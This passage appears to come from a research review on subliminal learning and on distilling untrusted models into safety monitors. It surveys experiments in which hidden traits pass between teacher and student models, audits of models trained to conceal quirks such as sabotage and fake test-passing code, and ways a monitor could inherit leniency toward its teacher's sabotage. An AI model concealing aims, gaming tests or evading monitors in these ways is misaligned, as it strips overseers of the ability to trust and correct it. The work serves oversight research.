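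Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. At rank 32, the student trained on the wolf-lover's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when the prompt was empty. With the cat and eagle students, applying the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt preserved most of the effect, while applying it everywhere except that word removed the effect. This dependence would not protect a monitor, which usually gets the same instruction in training and in use.

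In reply, Feng (2026) pointed out in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, although lower ranks need higher rates in their version of LoRA. Feng reproduced their curve at that rate, then tuned the rate separately for each rank. With 10,000 examples, models trained at low ranks now acquired the trait, but those trained at rank 256 or with full training still did not at any learning rate. With 250,000 examples, models acquired the trait at every LoRA rank, and full training came close as the number of examples approached a million. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times helped less than using 25,800 different ones twice.

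Other results count against the claim that LoRA is necessary. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full training in a model of 160 million parameters. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained students on a biased model's full output probabilities for 5,000 unrelated prompts. The students preferred Fanta, the biased model's hidden favourite, in 74% of answers after full training and 70% after LoRA. Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but when Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 examples and tuned settings, the same model chose the teacher's animal almost every time.

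Calling the transfer an artifact of LoRA therefore seems too strong, but LoRA does make a difference when data is scarce, as it usually is for monitors. Gleipnir's add-ons are LoRA adapters trained on 7,836 transcripts, and Storf and colleagues used rank-32 LoRA in a pilot that trained a monitor on hard labels. If monitors behaved like the models in the number experiments, training all their weights on so few examples would transfer less than LoRA would.

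A developer could also miss the trait by testing only what the student writes. In one of Feng's full training runs, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, even though the probability it gave to "cat" was rising steadily. A monitor's score is a probability, so a shift too small to change any written answer could still change which transcripts it flags.

### Transfer between different models

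Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether teacher and student must have the same starting point. They used small models that differ in known ways and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how many students ended with a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among only those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
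|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain, so traits can pass between models that don't share weights. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a push when the weights are shared and leaves other cases open. But the effect between different models is usually tiny, and in one of the two model families the strongest cases often came after long training that had also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

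Transfer was much more reliable when students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. These students were trained with reverse KL, which had protected students from the teacher's mistakes in Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments but doesn't protect them from picking up hidden preferences.

However, part of this transfer was hardly hidden, because the teacher's probabilities included one for the word "bear" at every position, even though the texts never mentioned bears. When Tang and colleagues trained on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply. Almost no transfer remained from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one. A monitor that learns only the probabilities of "harmful" and "benign" doesn't receive probabilities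 for words like "bear".

Transfer can also depend on direction. The 160-million-parameter model passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. If this held generally, small monitors would pick up few traits from larger models, but the result comes from one model, and some other small models did learn from larger ones.

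Draganov and colleagues found that a hidden preference can pass between model families through ordinary text even after developers filter the data.

### What a verdict can carry

No published experiment appears to have trained a monitor on a teacher's verdicts alone and then looked for an unrelated trait. Several come close.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The same model, instructed to love a particular animal, then acted as a judge and picked the best and worst lists. One student was trained to prefer the list labeled best, and a comparison student was trained with the labels swapped. The paper compared the probabilities that the two students gave the judge's animal on 50 questions. The first student's probability was higher 82% of the time for cats, 96% for lions and 52%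 for pandas, compared with about 50% expected if there were no effect.

The researchers based the judge's choices on how much more likely the model was to write each list with the instruction than without it, which isolates the trait from everything else the judge might consider. Picking the best and worst of five lists also conveys up to 4.3 bits, since there are 20 possible choices. When the researchers instead asked the judge which of two lists it preferred, the effect was weak and often went the wrong way.

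*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) didn't isolate the trait in this way. Student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that favoured a particular animal gave each text a single score as its reward. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's. The shifts were small, changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by 2% to 18%. With judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the student's preferences moved in seven of twelve settings, though not always in the judge's direction. The student's answers changed in four.

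All those judges were copies of the student's own starting model. When Kim and Choi used judges from another family, or larger judges with 8 billion parameters, they detected no transfer in any setting. The new judges' scores still reflected their favourite animals, but these judges favoured different texts, and rewarding those texts didn't push the student towards the animal. This setup is the closest to that of most monitors, whose teachers are much larger and come from another family. The experiments could still have missed an effect, because the effects were small even with matching models.

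A preference for one answer is more relevant to a monitor's task than a fondness for animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a bias towards one letter in multiple-choice questions passed through unrelated data in seven of eight models. The shifts ranged from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. A monitor with a similar bias towards "benign" would raise too few alarms, although a developer could correct a uniform shift by resetting the threshold.

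The number of bits in the verdicts limits what they can convey, but the limit is loose. Hard labels for 8,688 transcripts contain at most 8,688 bits, or about one kilobyte. That is far less than in the number experiments, where each example held up to ten numbers below 1,000, or about 100 bits, so 10,000 examples could contain a million bits. But picking out one trait from a thousand takes only ten bits.

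Under the theorem, a trait can reach the student only through transcripts on which it changes the teacher's output. Suppose a trait raises the teacher's log-odds of harm by 0.1. A probability of 0.50 becomes 0.525, while one of 0.99 becomes 0.991, so most of the signal is in borderline cases. A hard label changes only if the shift moves the probability across 0.5, which will be rare. If the developer keeps only the hard labels that match known labels, as in Ferrao and Kumar's comparison, the teacher can influence the student only by affecting which transcripts the filter removes.

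Soft targets therefore carry more of a teacher's hidden traits than hard labels do, and rationales probably carry the most, since a teacher makes hundreds of word choices in each one. Monitors like those of Sinha and colleagues train on the kind of text that has already passed traits between model families. Ferrao and Kumar's students learn only a single probability per transcript, and their teacher can't share their starting weights because it has hundreds of times as many weights as the smaller student. Two techniques mentioned earlier would weaken the protection that different starting weights give. When a model serves as its own teacher, teacher and student share starting weights, as the theorem requires, though the teacher is then no less trusted than the student. Starting a student from some of a large teacher's weights, which Cheng and colleagues tried as a remedy for shortcuts, would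 partly restore the shared start with an untrusted teacher.

It is also unclear how much of a teacher's attitude a student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most experiments use teachers that love the animal, so they can't show whether the student learns to like it or only thinks of it more often. Kim and Choi found that judges told to hate an animal scored number lists much as judges told to love it did. The difference matters for a monitor because a student that learned to excuse credential theft would be dangerous, while one that only became more sensitive to credentials might catch more thefts.

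## Taking skill from an untrusted model without its aims

A developer who trains a monitor on an untrusted model's verdicts wants the model's skill at judging and none of its aims. Prasanna and colleagues argue that the developer gains something even if the aims come along. They call the argument the distillation double bind, and it has three steps:

1. A weak student that trains on a misaligned teacher's outputs either picks up the teacher's aims or doesn't.
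2. If it does, it will be worse than the teacher at hiding them, so an audit (a search for hidden aims through questions and staged tests) can find them. That is evidence about the teacher, whose own audit may have come back clean.
3. If it doesn't, it can still learn some of the teacher's skills, and the developer has a more capable trusted model.

Step 2 assumes that auditors can catch a misaligned model that doesn't hide well. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on five models. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Step 3 assumes that skill passes to the student. This is at least partly true for monitors, since Gleipnir's 4B student closed about half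 of the gap to its teacher.

The argument fails if the student inherits both the aims and enough skill to hide them. The audit would then find no problem, and the developer would treat a misaligned model as trusted. Prasanna and colleagues consider this particularly dangerous in a monitor, because it could be lenient about exactly the actions that its teacher would try to take undetected when working as an agent.

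A monitor may also need very little skill to hide an inherited aim. A chatbot hiding one has to recognise that it is being audited and give consistent false answers to many questions, whereas a monitor that returns a single number needs only to score one kind of harm too low. An audit will miss this unless it happens to include transcripts showing that kind of harm.

### Why skill and aims might come apart

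The experiments build on *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a June 2025 Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's main reason for hope is that the developer controls the distillation data. To make a powerful model, a company has to use whatever training works best, even if some of it teaches bad habits. Once the model exists, the company can have it produce examples of almost any task and choose which ones a new model learns from.

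Suppose a company trains a model on programming tasks that are easy to cheat on, and the model learns to cheat, which leads it to scheme. The company might be able to train it not to cheat on one set of tasks, even if it goes on scheming. The company could then collect the model's solutions to those tasks, discard any that still cheat, and train an older, harmless model on the rest. The older model would learn to program without being rewarded for cheating, which is what led the first model to scheme.

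Some earlier work supports the idea that distillation copies a model's behavior but not the abilities it doesn't use. Prasanna and colleagues cite an experiment on models that had learned to suppress a skill. Such models often still have the skill, but new student models trained on their outputs did not acquire it.

Greenblatt also hopes, more speculatively, that a student that learns from a schemer's outputs might predict a range of agents that could have produced them, rather than becoming one consistent schemer. Some of those agents would have poor strategies, so people would have a better chance of catching them.

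The essay lists several ways the plan could fail. Some examples could contain sabotage too subtle for people or filters to detect. The examples could also carry so much information about the teacher that training rebuilds similar internals in the student, even if every example is harmless. A month after the essay, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, which is evidence for something like this. Finally, any sufficiently capable model might end up scheming when a company trains it to perform well. Greenblatt thinks this might be "basically hopeless to handle", but it is the least worrying possibility for a monitor with four billion parameters.

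The "weak" student in Greenblatt's essay is about as large as the teacher, rather than a small monitor, and in a central case it is the teacher's own base model. The goal is to recover nearly all of the teacher's abilities, not to save money on running the model. A monitor needs only one of those abilities, which should make it easier to choose data that teaches little else. Greenblatt rates the whole family of techniques as "mildly to moderately promising".

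### Copying maths without a favourite animal

To test whether skill can pass without a trait, Prasanna and colleagues used maths as the skill and a favourite animal as a stand-in for misalignment. They told the teacher, Qwen3-30B, to love owls, wolves or elephants and to let this show in its answers. They trained the student, Llama-3.3-70B, on 16,000 of those answers, 60% of them to ordinary chat requests and 40% to olympiad maths problems. The researchers removed every answer that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, or that Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged.

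The student picked up the teacher's preference despite the filter. After training, it named the teacher's animal as its favourite 34% of the time, up from about 1%, and solved 77% of the test problems, up from 40%. About 15% of the improvement in maths came from learning to put answers in the required format, and the rest appears to be real skill.

The researchers then changed the training data in several ways. The figures below are averages over the three animals.

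| What the student trained on | Named the teacher's animal | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 answers, once each | 34% | 77% |
| The same answers, with reworded questions | 22% | 78% |
| The same answers, reworded a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
| The same answers, reworded whole | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 answers, 16 times each | 2% | about 77% |

The student often shortened long solutions when it reworded them in one go, which removed much of the reasoning it was supposed to learn. Rewording in chunks of about 1,400 characters kept more of the reasoning but also more of the preference. Rewording only the questions did not reduce accuracy, but it removed only about a third of the preference. Replacing 5 to 20% of the teacher's answers with the student's own reduced both the skill and the preference.

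Repeating a small number of answers worked best. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the student with 1,000 answers trained for as long as the one with 16,000. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that a student that sees the same answers many times memorises their wording instead of learning the faint pattern they share, but have not shown this is the cause. Feng's results with number lists suggest the same thing.

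It is uncertain whether this would work for a monitor. A thousand worked solutions can teach a lot of maths because each contains many steps of reasoning, whereas each verdict is only one number. On the other hand, Ferrao and Kumar's 9B monitor got most of its improvement from 996 transcripts. Burns and colleagues also found that students begin to learn their teachers' mistakes when they train for longer, so a monitor that sees a wrong verdict sixteen times may be more likely to memorise it.

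The experiment can't show the effect of the capacity gap, because the student has more than twice as many parameters as the teacher. The teacher was better at maths because of how its developers had trained it, not because of its size. A 70-billion-parameter student has ample capacity to learn both the maths and the animal trait. A 4-billion-parameter monitor trained by a 2.8-trillion-parameter teacher may learn only part of the teacher's judgment, and nobody has tested whether that part would be the skill or the trait.

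Prasanna and colleagues had to add the chat answers because maths solutions alone did not pass on much of the preference. They think this is because a maths solution leaves the writer few choices. That is encouraging for monitors that return only a probability, since a verdict of "harmful" or "benign" leaves even fewer choices.

### Blocking a trait that nobody has identified

Prasanna and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which gives the student a prompt requesting the unwanted trait throughout training. If the prompt already says "You love owls", the student can match the teacher's answers without changing its own preferences. The researchers then remove the prompt for testing, and ideally the trait disappears too.

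This worked about as well as repetition when the prompt named the right animal, and it didn't harm the student's maths. It worked less well when the prompt said that the student loved animals in general, or that it loved Hedwig (the owl in the Harry Potter books). The more closely the prompt described the real preference, the less of that preference the student picked up.

A developer who worries that the teacher has hidden aims doesn't know which aims to name in the monitor's prompt. The prompt might have to be as specific as "You excuse agents that borrow other people's access tokens". A developer who knew that much about the teacher could review its verdicts on access tokens instead.

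Other defences also require the developer to know which trait to block. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limit how far a student's internal activations can move along one direction during training. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of accuracy, but the developer has to find the direction for that trait first. Filtering often fails even when the developer knows what to look for. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes experiments in which students picked up traits such as displays of negative emotion, and removing every prompt and answer that mentioned the trait generally didn't prevent this.

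*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that can find and block a trait without prior knowledge of it. A developer of monitors would need this ability, but the experiments cover only one 7B model that served as both teacher and student. The method also assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks. A teacher that misjudges only one kind of sabotage, or that behaves badly only in response to a certain trigger, would violate that assumption.

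Animal preferences may also be easier or harder to block than the habits that would ruin a monitor. One such habit is motivated reasoning, in which a model settles on a choice first and then makes up a justification. The teacher in Koghuashvili (2026), *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes rationalised breaking rules to take them. Students from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families all became motivated reasoners after training on its reasoning and answers. This could happen even when the training dilemmas allowed either choice, so a filter for rule-breaking would have found none. A monitor that picked up this habit from a teacher's rationales could become good at writing innocent explanations for the behaviour it reviews, and then accept them.

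### Asking the student what the teacher hides

For the other half of the argument, Prasanna and colleagues used 14 teachers from AuditBench, a collection of models for testing audits. Each was a version of Llama-3.3-70B with a different hidden quirk. One subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another responds to impossible programming problems with fake solutions that only pass the tests. AuditBench's developers had taught each model its quirk through invented documents describing it, then trained the model not to admit to it.

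The student was the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B. It trained on each teacher's answers to everyday chat requests, using the probabilities of the teacher's 20 most likely tokens at every position. The researchers then asked teachers and students 50 questions, such as what makes them different from other AI assistants. They asked each question four times under each of three instructions, which pressed the model increasingly hard to confess.

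| Instruction to the model | Teachers that confessed | Students that confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Only gives the model a name | 4% | 16% |
| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness about it | 7% | 40% |
| Orders the model to state its goal and never to deny having one | 22% | 65% |

The percentages are shares of answers, averaged over the 14 quirks. The comparison slightly favours the students, because the researchers tested each student at 35 points during training and reported its highest rate, but tested each teacher only once. They estimate that with 35 attempts the teachers would have reached about 6%, 10% and 26%, which is still far below the students.

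The students had apparently learned most of this from something other than visible examples of the quirk. Removing every answer that displayed the quirk did not significantly change how often students confessed. One teacher becomes peppier over the course of a conversation, which can't be seen in single answers. Its students still described the habit in more than 80% of their answers under the strictest instruction.

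For some quirks, confessions became more common early in training and then rarer again. Prasanna and colleagues think the student learns the quirk first and learns to conceal it later. The decline largely disappeared with teachers that had never learned to conceal anything, which supports this explanation. Greenblatt had predicted a similar period of confession for students of a teacher that secretly sabotages its work. The student must understand the sabotage to imitate it, and may understand it before becoming misaligned enough to lie. Greenblatt suggests putting the most suspicious examples last and questioning the student throughout training. An auditor who examined only the finished student could miss the period when it would confess.

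### How much a confession proves

A student model's confession is evidence about its teacher only if students of harmless teachers don't confess too. Someone raised this point on Redwood Research's blog, and a reply from Redwood Research said it was "pretty unlikely" that an aligned teacher would produce a misaligned student. An aligned teacher's student can still have lesser faults. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) note in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that distillation can make small models less truthful and worse at moral judgments even if they do just as well at their main task.

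Prasanna, who posts on LessWrong as SebastianP, has proposed a baseline in which developers also train a student on a trusted model's outputs and check that it stays harmless. Prasanna and colleagues ran a control of this kind with a teacher that had no quirk. Under the strictest instruction, its student matched 12 of the 14 quirks in at most 1.5% of answers. It matched the other two in 16.5%, mostly because a model told to name a goal often invents one about keeping users engaged.

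Those figures come from a judge that knew which quirk to look for, and a real auditor wouldn't. The researchers therefore gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 some answers and asked it to describe any hidden quirk. From three answers under the strictest instruction, it identified at least the quirk's topic 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers. With 50 answers, however, it described the exact quirk more often for teachers (62%) than for students (49%). The students' answers tended to reveal the topic without the details. One student's answers mentioned that it cared about animal welfare, for example, but not that it would withhold information from users who might harm animals.

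The auditor also raised many false alarms. After reading 50 answers from the student with the harmless teacher, it concluded that there was no hidden quirk only 18% of the time. It therefore claimed to have found one in the other 82%. Even if it always claimed to find one in the students of misaligned teachers, the claim alone would multiply the odds that a teacher is misaligned by at most

$$\frac{1}{0.82} \approx 1.2.$$

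A developer who had put the chance of misalignment at 10% would raise it to about 12%. Most of the evidence has to come from the content of the confession. A student that keeps describing the same specific and unusual goal is much stronger evidence than one that vaguely mentions user engagement.

Greenblatt doubts that this kind of evidence would persuade sceptics on its own, because it depends on complicated experiments that are hard to check. A specific act of sabotage that people can read and understand would be more convincing. SebastianP thinks that laypeople might be moderately convinced if a model turned bad by imitating a teacher model, and hopes that safety researchers would at least distrust the teacher's research and strengthen the controls on it.

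Students also can't confess quirks that their teachers don't know they have. AuditBench has a second set of models with the same quirks, trained to conceal them by a different method. As teachers, these models confessed in 0.3% of answers under the strictest instruction, and their students in only 7%. Prasanna and colleagues think these teachers had probably lost much of their awareness of their quirks, although stronger concealment could also explain the results. When a tool translated the models' internal activations into text, the text mentioned the quirk 5 to 6% of the time for these teachers, compared with 32 to 41% for the original ones.

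An audit may get a monitor's teacher to admit that it deliberately excuses its own sabotage. But if the teacher sincerely thinks an agent may borrow an administrator's token, it has no deception to admit, so the audit may miss the mistake.

### What a small monitor reveals about its teacher

All the confession rates above come from 70-billion-parameter students. When Prasanna and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data, it confessed in only 18% of answers under the strictest instruction, compared with 65% for the larger student. The 8B student's rate was slightly below the teachers' own rate of 22%.

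The 8B model is smaller than the 70B model and comes from a separate pretraining run, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of size and pretraining. But pretraining seems to matter a great deal. Llama-3.1-70B, which shares the teachers' pretraining but not their later training, reached 63%. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares two students of nearly equal size that trained on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The 7B Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and the 8B Llama student did so in a few percent.

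A small monitor almost always differs from its teacher in both size and pretraining, so a clean audit of the monitor says little about the teacher. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the teacher is misaligned, and has an audit that finds an inherited aim 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the teacher's aims would reach a student with the same base model 70% of the time, a misaligned teacher would still produce a clean audit with probability $1 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.37$. After a clean audit, the chance that the teacher is misaligned falls to

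$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.37}{0.2 \times 0.37 + 0.8} \approx 8.5\%.$$

If the aims would transfer to an unrelated small student only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 18.5%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. These probabilities are invented, but any others with the same large difference in transfer rates would lead to the same conclusion.

Prasanna and colleagues have therefore narrowed their proposal to distilling the untrusted model into its own earlier version, from before reinforcement learning. That version shares the untrusted model's pretraining and may be less able to recognise tests, since reinforcement learning tends to make models remark more often that they are being tested. But if the untrusted model is very capable, its earlier version will be too, and may already be able to hide what it learns.

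Shared pretraining may also help the student learn to evade audits. The plan relies on ordinary chat data passing on the teacher's aims but not its skill at evasion. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills can also pass through unrelated data. A Qwen model that had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated requests. A student with the same starting point trained on those answers and became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters. A student from the Nemotron family gained nothing, although it could learn the task easily from direct examples. Letter counting is much simpler than evading an audit, but the result suggests that the students most likely to reveal a teacher's aims are also the most likely to pick up its hidden skills.

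Weak transfer is good for the monitor, because the developer wants only the teacher's judgment. But the 8B student's low confession rate is only weak evidence that little transferred, because it measures what the student said about itself, and a student could pick up some of a quirk without being able to describe it. The favourite animal also passed from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student, so different pretraining doesn't block all transfer. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that an animal preference transfers more easily because it is so simple, and a habit of judging one kind of harm too leniently might also be simple enough to transfer.

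A developer who wants both benefits would therefore need two students. The developer would audit a large one that shares the teacher's base model and use a small one from another family as the monitor. The large student costs far more to train and question, but the developer has to do this only once per teacher. Questioning can't reveal the aims of a monitor that returns only a number, so the developer would have to test it on transcripts of known harm, including kinds that the teacher might have had a reason to excuse.

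Neither experiment tests the double bind as a whole. That would require a teacher that evades audits because it can recognise them, and no existing test model does this reliably. AuditBench's models deny having secrets because their developers trained them to, which is a shallower habit that a student is probably less likely to pick up. The experiments also leave out models that reason before they answer. If such a model could hide messages in its reasoning, it might pass on both its aims and the ability to conceal them.
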